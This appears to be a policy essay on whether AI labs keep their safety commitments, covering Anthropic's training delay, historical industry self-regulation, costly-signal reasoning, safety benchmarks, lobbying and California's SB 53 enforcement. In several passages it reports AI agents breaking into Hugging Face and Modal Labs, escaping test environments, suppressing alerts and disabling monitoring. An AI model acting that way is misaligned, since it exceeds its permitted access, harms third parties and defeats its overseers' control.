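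Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, eleven days after a stock market debut that raised $81 billion. The rise suggests that investors didn't expect the delay to do much harm to the business, though it doesn't prove that they welcomed it, because many things move a newly listed share.

Amodei called Anthropic's six-week delay of one training run "very substantial" in such a close race. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that it would delay the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continued during the delay.

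The less prominent 14-day wait could matter more, because it applies to every new frontier model. The group estimates that if Anthropic kept it up throughout a period of rapid AI-driven progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. Amodei wants a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days. By the same model, that would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

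All these figures are medians of very wide ranges, come from a group that wants a far longer slowdown, and measure only time. Anthropic said the delay was meant to improve security and alignment, and six weeks of good work on either could be worth more than three days. But Amodei's paragraph on the delay includes no measure of the standard the company wants to reach, so outsiders will find it hard to judge in January whether the company has met it.

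Outsiders also cannot easily tell what Anthropic gave up. One commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, asked whether the pause was "safety-washing", since the company might just have finished pretraining other models and been about to use its computers for later stages of training anyway. Another replied that if the pause were a cover for racing ahead, someone inside would probably expose it. A third said that transferring researchers was a real sacrifice. The suspicion is reasonable, but nobody in the discussion had evidence for it.

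Other critics accept that the delay is real but object to the strategy behind it. Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", although he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely. Lifland instead wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate a slowdown with China, because he thinks making superhuman AI safe will take many years. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that Anthropic needs to lead, since Amodei admits that his "Race to the Top" also works to some extent for a company that is behind. Mowshowitz argues that spreading the industry's best practices is not worth speeding up AI development if those practices are still inadequate.

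Amodei describes the new measures as first steps that he hopes to formalise over time. As of early December, the law he wants did not exist, and nothing in Anthropic's policy had required the delay. The company could start pretraining in January, or end the 14-day experiment, without breaking any published rule.

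## Does the historical pattern carry over to AI labs?

Anthropic's record on pausing covers one lab and three years. Older industries offer a longer record, and many critics of the labs reason from it, usually without spelling out the steps. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Industries have tended to weaken or miss their pledges when keeping them was expensive, the results were hard to observe and nobody punished a failure.
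2. AI labs' safety commitments are expensive to keep and hard to observe, and labs can abandon them without much penalty.
3. Nothing else about AI labs is strong enough to change the outcome.
4. AI labs' pledges will therefore tend to weaken when they become expensive.

The conclusion describes a tendency, so one lab keeping or breaking an expensive promise wouldn't be enough to prove or refute it.

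### How often pledges fail

The best-known cases are a biased sample. The cocoa protocol and Responsible Care became famous partly because they disappointed people, and journalists have little to write about when a company keeps a pledge.

Jiang and colleagues studied corporate climate targets for 2020 using a large database of targets rather than a list of scandals, which would overrepresent failures. Most of the firms reported meeting their targets, though targets disappeared more often in the energy industry, where cutting emissions is probably most expensive. The history therefore suggests that expensive pledges are more likely to fail, but it doesn't show that most pledges fail.

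Some self-regulation has worked. American nuclear operators improved their plants, and chemical companies in Responsible Care had fewer accidents, although the programme did not reduce their emissions. In both cases one of the conditions for failure was missing. A federal agency could close a nuclear plant, and a chemical company can't hide an explosion or avoid paying for it. These exceptions fit the argument, but they may be weak evidence for it, since anyone who already knows the outcomes can find conditions that separate the successes from the failures. AI labs are a fairer test because many of their promises are not yet expensive to keep, so we don't yet know whether the labs will keep them.

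### What outsiders can see and punish

Few people dispute that slowing down would hurt the labs. The lab employees who signed the July petition described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development, as quoted in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). A slowdown would also affect investors outside the labs, since roughly 40% of the stock market is tied to expectations about AI, according to Axios.

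Outsiders can check some promises more easily than others. Anyone can see whether a lab has published a safety framework, but hardly anyone outside OpenAI could tell how much computing power its Superalignment team received. Outsiders also measure some risks, as METR did when it estimated how fast Anthropic was improving its models. Accidents can expose a lab too. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and Modal Labs, people outside OpenAI were in a position to notice. But while researchers can count toxic emissions or children working on cocoa farms, they can't count catastrophes that haven't happened, and a careless lab could go years without a disaster, just as a careful one could.

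Employees can punish an AI lab by leaving, unlike in most of the older industries. A chocolate maker could replace its staff far more easily than a lab can replace its best researchers. Still, the departure of Superalignment's leaders drew attention to the team's shortage of computing power but did not save the team. Investors have been more forgiving than staff. Nine months after dropping its promise to pause, Anthropic raised far more money from them than California's fines would take away.

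The historical pattern therefore fits AI labs' promises about internal conduct, such as how much they spend on safety or how cautiously staff assess dangerous capabilities, better than it fits their promises to publish a document or delay a release.

### What might make AI labs different

Some labs were founded by people who shared the critics' fears. Amodei was working on AI risk by 2016, years before he co-founded Anthropic, whereas Nike's founders didn't start the company out of concern about sweatshops. Founders like Amodei may keep a promise even when it no longer helps the company's reputation. But the fair trade movement was also built by people who believed in its cause, and Fair Trade USA still loosened its rules.

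Anthropic's founders also accepted the critics' diagnosis more readily than their demand to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that slowing down "made little sense" in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By September 2026, he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. Less than seven months earlier, Anthropic had dropped its general duty to pause.

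Fear of an accident is another possible safeguard, as it was in nuclear power. Amodei argues that every leading lab should act as if the Hugging Face break-in had happened to it. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents, equally indifferent to its instructions, could take over the entire internet. The break-in led OpenAI to pause training, and Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". But AI labs don't share the cost of one another's accidents, whereas nuclear operators must, and a lab that restrains itself is still exposed to an accident at a rival.

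The most important difference may be that some AI lab leaders ask for binding law, which chemical and chocolate companies generally hoped to avoid. In June 2026 Anthropic became the first leading lab to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development, according to Axios. The federal law Amodei proposed in November would require risk assessments, audits and evaluators based inside the labs. It would also limit how quickly companies could use AI to improve AI, and control the pace of development more broadly. If Congress passed such a law, labs could no longer abandon their promises without penalty.

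In October Politico published a leaked draft bill that Anthropic had privately proposed to a few congressional offices. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) explains that the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

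Even then, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, reports that the court would owe no deference to the department or to independent evaluators, and would have to consider how blocking the model might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode noted that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. The draft would also override state laws on frontier AI and stop state courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

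Hashim found the draft much weaker overall than the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in July, though better on security and on models that escape containment. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, defended the draft in a statement quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He said policymakers had wanted to see the company's existing proposals as a bill, and newer ideas about pacing were not ready to be written as legislation. After the backlash, he also promised to revise the section on state laws. Six weeks later, Amodei wrote that states should be free to go further in most areas, and that complying with a federal law should not protect a company from liability for negligence.

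A weak law can head off a stronger one, just as a voluntary pledge can, so a lab's request for regulation has to be judged by its terms. Anthropic had an understandable reason to want limits on the government, which had forced it to suspend two models that summer, and it moved closer to its critics' position after the terms of its request leaked. But the public saw those terms only because of the leak.

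A lab also risks little by asking for a law that is unlikely to pass. Trump rejected the calls for regulation in September, and Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that Amodei's proposals were received coldly outside Anthropic. Labs will show more of what they want if a strict bill comes close to a vote and their lobbyists have to defend its clauses or try to weaken them.

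### The race to the top

Amodei's "Race to the Top" is the most developed argument for expecting AI labs to do better than the historical pattern. He assumes that several companies will build powerful AI whether or not Anthropic exists. A careful company can publish safety techniques for others to copy, and risk analyses that help the public hold the industry to account. It can also attract researchers who care about safety, which gives its rivals a reason to adopt the same practices even if they aren't well-meaning. Amodei compares the effect to Adam Smith's invisible hand, and stresses that by "race" he doesn't mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

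If he is right, competition can supply some of the punishment that regulators don't. Evaluators based inside the labs are a promising example. Anthropic committed to them unilaterally in September, and by the end of the month six companies had signed the White House accord, which Amodei says advocated similar steps across the industry. But the summer's break-ins had given every lab a reason to accept more scrutiny, so it is hard to know how much Anthropic's commitment contributed.

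Amodei concedes that the strategy works better for the company in the lead, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz thinks spreading the industry's current safety practices doesn't justify that acceleration. He also worries that candidates who want a job at Anthropic may praise whatever practice they think the company wants to hear about, giving rivals a false idea of what matters to recruits.

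Competition for recruits also favours practices they can see, such as a published safety framework, over those they can't easily check, such as how carefully staff test a model. The promise to pause was probably Anthropic's best-known responsible practice, but competition for talent did not save it. By June 2026 OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned their own versions, so companies can evidently copy one another's retreats as well as their improvements. The race to the top probably spreads visible practices that require little sacrifice, but there is little sign yet that it protects more demanding ones.

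### Safety as an argument for private control

Other critics think the labs' safety talk is a problem even when the labs keep their word, because it helps justify leaving AI under their control. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei is probably sincere. He objects that every part of Amodei's plan benefits Anthropic, which was already ahead and already doing the testing it wanted the government to require of others. He also expects Anthropic to revise its proposals when they get in its way.

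Karpf is most persuasive on the evaluators. Amodei cites bank supervisors as a precedent, but Karpf notes that banks admit them because governments require it and can impose heavy fines. Without such requirements and penalties, he expects evaluators to be more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before the energy company collapsed. He thinks evaluators who are paid a fraction of what the lab employees beside them earn will eventually apply to work for the lab.

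His claim that every proposal benefits Anthropic is less convincing. Evaluators could embarrass the first company to admit them, and a slowdown could give rivals time to catch up. Anthropic's interest in a proposal is a good reason to examine its details, but a rule can benefit the leading company and still reduce the danger.

In *Sociology and the Politics of AI*, Gane and Burrows (2026) argue more broadly that among the investors, founders and government buyers behind large AI systems, the language of AI safety "often secures legitimacy for private control". In their account, when people come to see a technology as a threat to human existence, organisations that claim to be its stewards gain influence over policy. This is plausible, but the article offers little evidence about AI labs. It deals mainly with the investor Peter Thiel and a libertarian book from 1997, and Gane and Burrows say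 they are tracing shared ideas without trying to show causation.

The events of 2026 only partly fit their claim. The White House invited the largest companies to help settle rules that it then kept private. But warnings of danger also reduced the labs' control. In April, Anthropic disclosed that its Mythos model could find and exploit hidden software flaws, which, according to Axios, pushed the Trump administration into acting as the industry's gatekeeper.

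Campaigners who wanted AI development to stop made a more specific accusation. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Leahy and Gabe complained that people who privately favoured a halt were publicly endorsing responsible scaling policies. Labs could then present a halt as extreme and scaling policies as the reasonable compromise. One commenter answered that a person who wants a minimum wage of $20 can honestly campaign for $15 if it has a better chance. This defends the endorsers' honesty well but doesn't address the effect of their compromise. If the compromise helped labs resist a halt, the campaigners were left with neither the halt nor the compromise once Anthropic removed its duty to pause, though a halt may never have been achievable.

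To be satisfied, these critics would need to see outsiders overrule a lab on something important. A perfect record of kept promises would not be enough, because the labs would still have chosen what to promise.

### The antitrust suit

On 18 September 2026, subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that the four named plaintiffs want to represent paying subscribers across the country. They say the companies made an illegal agreement on 12 September, when Amodei published his first essay on pacing and Altman, Elon Musk and Hassabis publicly agreed with it the same day. They argue that slower progress makes a subscription worth less. Huamani adds that the plaintiffs also cite the July petition as an early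 sign of coordination.

The plaintiffs object to rival labs agreeing among themselves to slow down. They don't object to a lab slowing down by itself, or to companies asking Congress for rules or for an exemption from antitrust law. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, argued that AI could "kill us all" if private agreements between powerful companies governed its safety. The plaintiffs therefore share some of Karpf's distrust of self-regulation, although they are suing for faster products.

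An agreement may be hard to prove. Executives who praise a proposal on social media have not necessarily agreed to carry it out, and a shared timetable for slowing down would be much stronger evidence. Amodei had foreseen the legal problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver to allow certain conversations about safety. Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption or a law to begin.

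Whatever the court decides, the suit makes it riskier for AI labs to agree on joint restraint. Antitrust concerns had already hampered Responsible Care and the banks' climate alliance. If labs can't coordinate without legal risk, they can only make individual promises, which are the hardest to keep under competition. A lab that never wanted to slow down can also cite the suit as a respectable reason why it can't.

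### Five predictions

If the historical argument is sound, it should predict how labs behave as well as whether their pledges last. Most of the evidence below was public before these predictions were written down, so a match supports the argument less than a successful forecast would.

| Prediction | What would contradict it | Verdict, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Labs adopt the language of safety quickly | Leading labs openly reject it for years | Borne out |
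| Labs accept procedures before limits on pace | Labs slow down before they agree to tests and audits | Borne out |
| Labs add exceptions as danger thresholds approach | Labs tighten their rules as thresholds approach | Borne out at Anthropic, undecided elsewhere |
| Labs change their rules before the rules bind | Labs carry out expensive rules as written | Undecided |
| Labs prefer auditors they choose | Labs support auditors assigned by someone else | Borne out, on thin evidence |

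The spread of safety language is the weakest evidence on whether the historical pattern carries over to AI labs. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published safety frameworks within months of Anthropic's, but the labs would have done the same if they had all sincerely meant to reform.

The fact that labs accepted procedures first is stronger evidence that the pattern carries over. The White House accord provides for controls and audits, but Basu summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Anthropic's first policy and the Seoul pledge are exceptions because both included promises to stop, though these applied only under conditions that no lab declared it had met. In practice, labs had been testing models and publishing frameworks for years before they began to delay training in 2026. Several of those delays followed accidents. According to a Fortune headline, OpenAI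 paused for a second time in late September after its agents again escaped a secure test environment.

The timing of Anthropic's exceptions fits the historical pattern. Anthropic broadened its exception for competitors seven months before its stricter safeguards first took effect, and narrowed its security standard in the month they did. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also added clauses about competitors to their frameworks in 2025, but outsiders can't tell how close either company was to a threshold at the time.

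Anthropic's record is mixed evidence on whether labs change their rules before those rules constrain them. It removed its general duty to pause before that duty ever required it to stop training. But it also built the weapons filters its policy required, despite the cost. Google left its promise in place but treated the release of Gemini 2.5 Pro as an exception.

The evidence on auditors comes largely from Anthropic's leaked bill, which would have let evaluators certify themselves and let labs pay them, as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. Hashim quotes Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI, who expected auditors to compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available". The FRONTIER Act would set standards for evaluators and license them, so whether labs support those provisions will be better evidence than one draft.

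It would count against the argument as a whole if at least two leading labs kept expensive promises about their internal conduct while a rival was gaining on them and no law forced them to. It would also count if labs tightened their rules as their models approached a threshold, or lobbied for a strict bill when it was likely to pass. Compliance with a new law would not count, because labs would face a penalty for not complying.

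Anthropic's delay in November is harder to fit into the argument, which is about pledges, because no pledge required the company to wait. If labs keep weakening their written rules while holding back more in practice, the argument will be right about the rules but will predict the danger poorly. One six-week delay and a few short pauses after accidents are too little to establish that pattern. Anthropic's decision in January, and whether it keeps its 14-day wait when a rival is close to overtaking it, will provide better evidence.

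## Which actions by a lab are evidence of substance

A 14-day wait is stronger evidence about a lab when a rival is close behind, because the lab then has more to lose by waiting. Economists call such an action a costly signal, and it informs observers because an insincere firm would lose more by it than it would gain. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) works out when such signals are informative in hiring, where employers can see an applicant's education but not how productive the applicant will be.

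In Spence's example, some workers produce 1 and others produce 2. A unit of education costs the first group 1 and the second group only 0.5. Employers pay 2 to anyone with enough education and 1 to everyone else, so getting enough education raises a worker's pay by 1. If employers require 1.5 units, the less productive workers don't get the education, because they would spend 1.5 to gain 1. The more productive workers do, because they spend only 0.75. Any requirement between 1 and 2 separates the groups, even if the education teaches them nothing useful.

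Likewise, an action separates sincere AI labs from insincere ones only if a sincere lab would gain from it overall and an insincere lab would lose. Delaying a release costs either kind of lab revenue, but a sincere lab also values the safety work it does in the meantime. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a delay costs $400 million and earns $300 million worth of trust from recruits, customers and officials. An insincere lab would lose $100 million overall. A sincere lab that values the safety work at $200 million would gain $100 million, so only the sincere lab would delay.

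Both labs would accept the delay if it cost only $200 million and refuse it if it cost $600 million, so a refusal at the higher cost would be little evidence of a lab's motives. The long pause that Anthropic's 2023 policy could have required may have been that expensive. Dropping the promise to pause is therefore weaker evidence of bad faith than it first appears, although it shows the limit of what the company would pay.

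A signal's value also changes over time. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) examines how hard it is to send a signal without doing what it stands for, and how the signal's meaning shifts as companies respond to incentives. A lab that published a safety framework in September 2023 stood out, but by 2026 several laws required one.

### Four ways to pay

In *Decoding Intentions* (2023), Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applied the idea of costly signals to AI. They described four types that political scientists had used to study how governments make threats and promises believable. The types differ mainly in when the sender incurs the cost.

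A lab ties its hands when it makes a public promise that it would suffer for breaking, such as a promise to test every model before release. It incurs sunk costs at the start, for example when it builds a large testing facility, and these costs remain whatever it does later. Instalment costs come in the future, as when a lab agrees to let others keep verifying how it uses its chips. Reducible costs also come at the start, but the lab can earn them back. For example, research that makes models easier to interpret may also lead to better products.

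Each type has a weakness. Tied hands work only if an audience will punish a broken promise, and most of the firms that missed their 2020 climate targets had no such audience. Sunk costs show what a lab was willing to spend, but a lab that has built a testing facility can still ignore the results. A lab that commits to instalments can stop paying them. And the more a lab ends up profiting from a reducible cost, the weaker that cost is as evidence of the lab's motives.

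The paper's example of an instalment cost is Anthropic's early decision to hold back Claude until another company had released a similar product. Anthropic gave up revenue and attention that it could not recover. The example also shows how hard such a signal is for outsiders to read, because few people knew at the time that Anthropic had a product to hold back.

### A worked example

Bayes' rule shows how far a signal should change an observer's mind. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there are 100 sincere labs and 100 insincere ones, and that 95 of the sincere labs and 90 of the insincere ones publish a safety framework. The chance that a lab with a framework is sincere is then 95 out of 185, or about 51%, so an observer who started at even odds has learned almost nothing.

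Now suppose that 40% of sincere labs and 10% of insincere labs would accept a costly delay. Out of 100 labs of each kind, 40 sincere labs and 10 insincere ones delay, so a lab that delays has an 80% chance of being sincere. How much an action changes the chance that a lab is sincere depends on how much more likely sincere labs are to take it than insincere ones. That ratio is 4 to 1 for the delay and barely more than 1 to 1 for the framework.

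A lab's inaction is also evidence. Five sincere labs and ten insincere ones publish no framework, so not publishing one lowers the chance that a lab is sincere to 33%. Publishing one changes that chance far less. Not delaying lowers it only to 40%, because most sincere labs don't delay either.

These results are sensitive to the assumptions. A sceptic who began by giving the lab a 10% chance of being sincere would reach only about 31% after the delay. If other reasons to delay, such as a shortage of chips, raised the share of insincere labs that would do so to 30%, an observer who began at even odds would reach 57% instead of 80%. Two delays with the same cause should count for little more than one. The example also treats sincerity as fixed, although a lab's leaders may change their minds or leave. A sincere lab can still build something dangerous.

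A lab that intends to follow safety rules has to write them down, but a lab with no such intention can easily publish a similar document. Observers therefore learn more from a safety framework's content than from its existence, especially when it sets a precise threshold that a rival's framework leaves vague.

### Safety research and misleading benchmarks

A lab that doesn't fear its own models may still fund much of the same safety research as one that does, because customers want models that follow instructions and make fewer mistakes. Total spending on safety research is therefore weak evidence that a lab takes the danger seriously. Research with no commercial use is better evidence, and so are published findings that embarrass the lab.

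In October 2026, for example, OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. A month later it published research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that California's attorney general cited both in a lawsuit against the company. OpenAI was already under investigation and may have wanted to look open, but publishing gave its opponents evidence to use against it.

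Scores on safety tests can mislead more easily. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examined whether safety benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, measure anything besides general ability. It combined the scores of 26 chat models on twelve tests of ability, including mathematics, medical knowledge and common-sense reasoning, into one capability score per model, weighting the tests to capture as much of the variation between models as possible. This score captured about 71% of that variation. The paper then compared the models' ranking by capability with their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100% means that the two rankings are identical, and a negative one means that more capable models tend to score as less safe.

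| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 33.2% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 28.5% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful conduct in text games | −49.9% |
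| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |

The ability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, so the first three safety benchmarks tracked general ability at least as closely as the ability tests tracked each other. A lab could have trained a larger model in the usual way, watched its scores on those three benchmarks rise and announced progress on safety, even though the larger model would probably have done worse on sycophancy.

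The choice of measure can also determine the result. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration (how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right), had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy across chat models. Another measure, which isolates calibration error, had a 20.1% correlation. Ren and colleagues also criticise Google DeepMind for reporting one part of a bias benchmark as a safety result. The benchmark's creators had included that part as a question-answering comparison, and it had a 76.8% correlation with capability.

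A lab may innocently choose a safety benchmark that correlates highly with capability, because the benchmark is standard and rivals report it too. Such a benchmark may still be useful, since a model that knows more medicine may well give less dangerous medical advice. But that improvement isn't evidence that the lab did anything extra for safety. Ren and colleagues recommend that new safety benchmarks report their correlation with capability, which would let readers see whether a model did better than its general ability predicts.

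The correlations are dated because they come from models such as Llama 3 70B, which are far weaker than the leading models of 2026. Later tests of sabotage or deception may show different correlations.

### Withholding a model

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic published a 244-page report on Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to release to the public. The University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* recounts that Anthropic considered a broad release irresponsible because the model could carry out cyberattacks. The company instead gave access to selected technology partners so they could strengthen their defences before attackers had anything similar.

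Anthropic's withholding its best model from general sale looks like a costly signal, but Pouladian (2026), in the newsletter article *The Compute Confession*, argued that the company was mainly short of hardware and did not have enough to run the model for everyone. If so, it gave up little by withholding the model, like the lab with a chip shortage in the worked example. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* objects to restricted access whatever the motive, because it gives more power to a few companies.

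Under the hardware explanation, Anthropic would release the model once it had more chips, whatever the state of its safeguards. By June it had released Fable 5 publicly, with filters that passed questions on risky topics to an older model. This fits the safety explanation somewhat better, though Anthropic could also have found more computing power by then.

The filters protected Anthropic's business as well as the public. They also covered distillation, in which developers train a model to imitate a stronger model's answers. At first, Fable 5 downgraded suspected distillation requests without notifying the user, and Anthropic apologised after researchers objected. Rules against distillation can keep dangerous abilities from spreading, but they also keep competitors from catching up cheaply.

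A suspension is weak evidence of a lab's motives if a government forces it. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) traces Anthropic's suspension of Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June to a directive that barred non-US nationals from using them. Anthropic's delays that autumn are better evidence, because no rule required them.

### Lobbying and political money

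A lab's support for a law can be a strong signal because the lab can't repeal the law on its own, but much depends on the law's details. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in September 2025, a year after he vetoed a broader bill. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that tech industry lobbying weakened SB 53 and that it lost safety and liability provisions before it became law.

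Anthropic endorsed SB 53 shortly before it passed, helping impose duties that the company could not later drop. Most of those duties matched what Anthropic already did, though, so it had to change less to comply than a developer with none of those practices would.

OpenAI had opposed California's SB 53, but in August 2026, a month after its models hacked Hugging Face, it asked the state to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The hack may have persuaded OpenAI's managers that they had been wrong. They may also have expected stricter rules anyway and wanted to help write them, and a large company can handle new paperwork more easily than a small rival. The timing limited what OpenAI risked by asking, because the legislature's session ended about a week later.

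CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta and a state senator have since introduced a bill to slow AI development with "speed limits". This is a harder test for labs, and how they lobby if the bill nears a vote will be better evidence than any early statement.

Political donations are harder to interpret. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz were early backers of Leading the Future, a political group launched in 2025 with more than $100 million to oppose strict state regulation of AI. Brockman gave as an individual. Donors can sincerely believe that 50 sets of state rules would do more harm than good and also want to avoid rules that cost them money.

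In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. The donation was consistent with the company's public position and risked angering the administration in Washington. It also earned goodwill among the politicians most likely to regulate the company. The donation was about 0.025% of the $81 billion that Anthropic raised in November, so its size is weak evidence of substance.

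### How a lab treats staff who object

Staff can often see whether a lab keeps a promise that outsiders can't check. A lab that silences its staff therefore weakens the evidence about all its other commitments.

In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign lifelong promises not to criticise the company. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would act responsibly, refused to sign even though he expected this to cost him most of his family's wealth. His refusal was a costly signal, because someone who did not believe the criticism would be unlikely to risk that much money to remain free to make it.

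Altman apologised, saying that he had not known about the threat to people's shares and that OpenAI had never taken any back. He had signed company documents that gave OpenAI the power to do so, though such terms can start as lawyers' boilerplate that executives barely read. The company then released former employees from their promise not to criticise it. An insincere lab would probably have done the same under such intense public pressure, so the release is weak evidence of OpenAI's motives. It still mattered because former employees could now speak openly about the company.

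In March 2025 Meta enforced a severance agreement that barred Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director, from disparaging the company. It obtained an emergency arbitration order that stopped her from promoting a critical memoir about Meta, which called her accusations false. Many companies enforce such agreements, but current employees who saw the order could reasonably conclude that Meta's written whistleblower policy would not protect them if they criticised the company in public.

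Altman also complained that *Decoding Intentions*, which Toner co-wrote while on OpenAI's board, harmed the company by comparing it with Anthropic. A chief executive can fairly expect a director not to praise a rival in print, but a director who oversees a company on the public's behalf also needs to be able to say when a rival has acted more carefully.

SB 53 protects some employees who report serious dangers, but *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) found that late amendments had narrowed who qualifies. The final text mainly covers people whose job is to assess or manage critical safety risks. An engineer elsewhere in the company who notices a problem may have to rely on older, more general laws.

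### Warnings to investors

The warning of catastrophic risk in Anthropic's leaked prospectus was candid and matched what the company's executives say in public. It also protected the company, because investors find it harder to sue over a risk the company has disclosed. The warning may even impress investors by suggesting that the product is powerful.

A lab would take on more risk by making specific disclosures, because investors could hold it to them. It could disclose how many times it had lost control of a model, what share of its computing power went to safety, or what finding would make it stop a training run. Observers can also compare what a lab tells investors with what it tells customers. Where the two differ, the prospectus is usually more reliable, because false statements in it carry heavier legal penalties.

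### Law as tied hands

A voluntary promise constrains a lab only as much as its audience is willing to enforce it. Since January 2026, SB 53 has given California's attorney general that enforcement role. A large developer must publish a framework, follow it, and avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or its own compliance. Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025) notes that only the attorney general can sue for the penalties. The developer must also send the state summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. These are due every three months by default, but JD Supra's *California SB 53* quotes a clause that lets the developer set another reasonable schedule.

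A lab may still rewrite its framework, but SB 53 requires it to publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days. A lab can therefore still weaken its commitments openly, but doing so quietly is riskier. Labs also have some choice about which promises become enforceable. In December 2025, Anthropic published a separate framework to comply with the California law and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. Its promise to pause was in the voluntary document, so California may never have been able to enforce it.

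The first public dispute came within weeks. In February 2026 a watchdog accused OpenAI of violating the law when it released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, and OpenAI denied it (Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim* (2026)). The watchdog read OpenAI's own framework as requiring extra safeguards for any model with high cyberattack abilities, while OpenAI said they applied only if the model could also act autonomously for long periods. A company that writes an ambiguous rule can thus benefit from the ambiguity later, even when the rule has legal force.

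The Hugging Face hack exposed another gap in California's AI safety law. Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days, or to the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. According to Inside Global Tech's *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2025), a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and a model's deception counts if it materially increases catastrophic risk. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* had praised the law for turning abstract debates into a duty that courts could evaluate. But in the first major test of that duty, state officials said that the hack did not meet the reporting threshold, according to Pho's *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026).

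Bonta used older laws instead. He opened an investigation and served a subpoena in September, then sued OpenAI on 16 November for unfair competition and creating a public nuisance. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports his allegation that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. OpenAI may have had defensible reasons for disclosing only some incidents. If a court finds that it hid the rest to protect its reputation, this will be a clear case of selective disclosure.

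The suit also treats OpenAI's promises about safety and security as deceptive. If that argument succeeds, California could enforce even voluntary commitments that are not in a legally required framework. OpenAI replied that the state had singled it out for a problem every major lab has found, and that it had published detailed technical and independent reports since the hack.

The penalties could be trivial or large, depending on how the court counts violations. California law allows $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, and the suit names two OpenAI entities. Eighty violations by each would cost them $400,000 in total. If the court counted every customer who saw a misleading promise as a separate violation, the total would be far higher. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged violations.

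Other states have targeted different harms. Florida sued OpenAI in June, mainly over ChatGPT's effects on users. The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI* reports that four of the ten counts concern deceptive or unfair practices. Florida also wants to hold Altman personally liable. A penalty that an executive pays would constrain the company more than a fine it can treat as a business expense.

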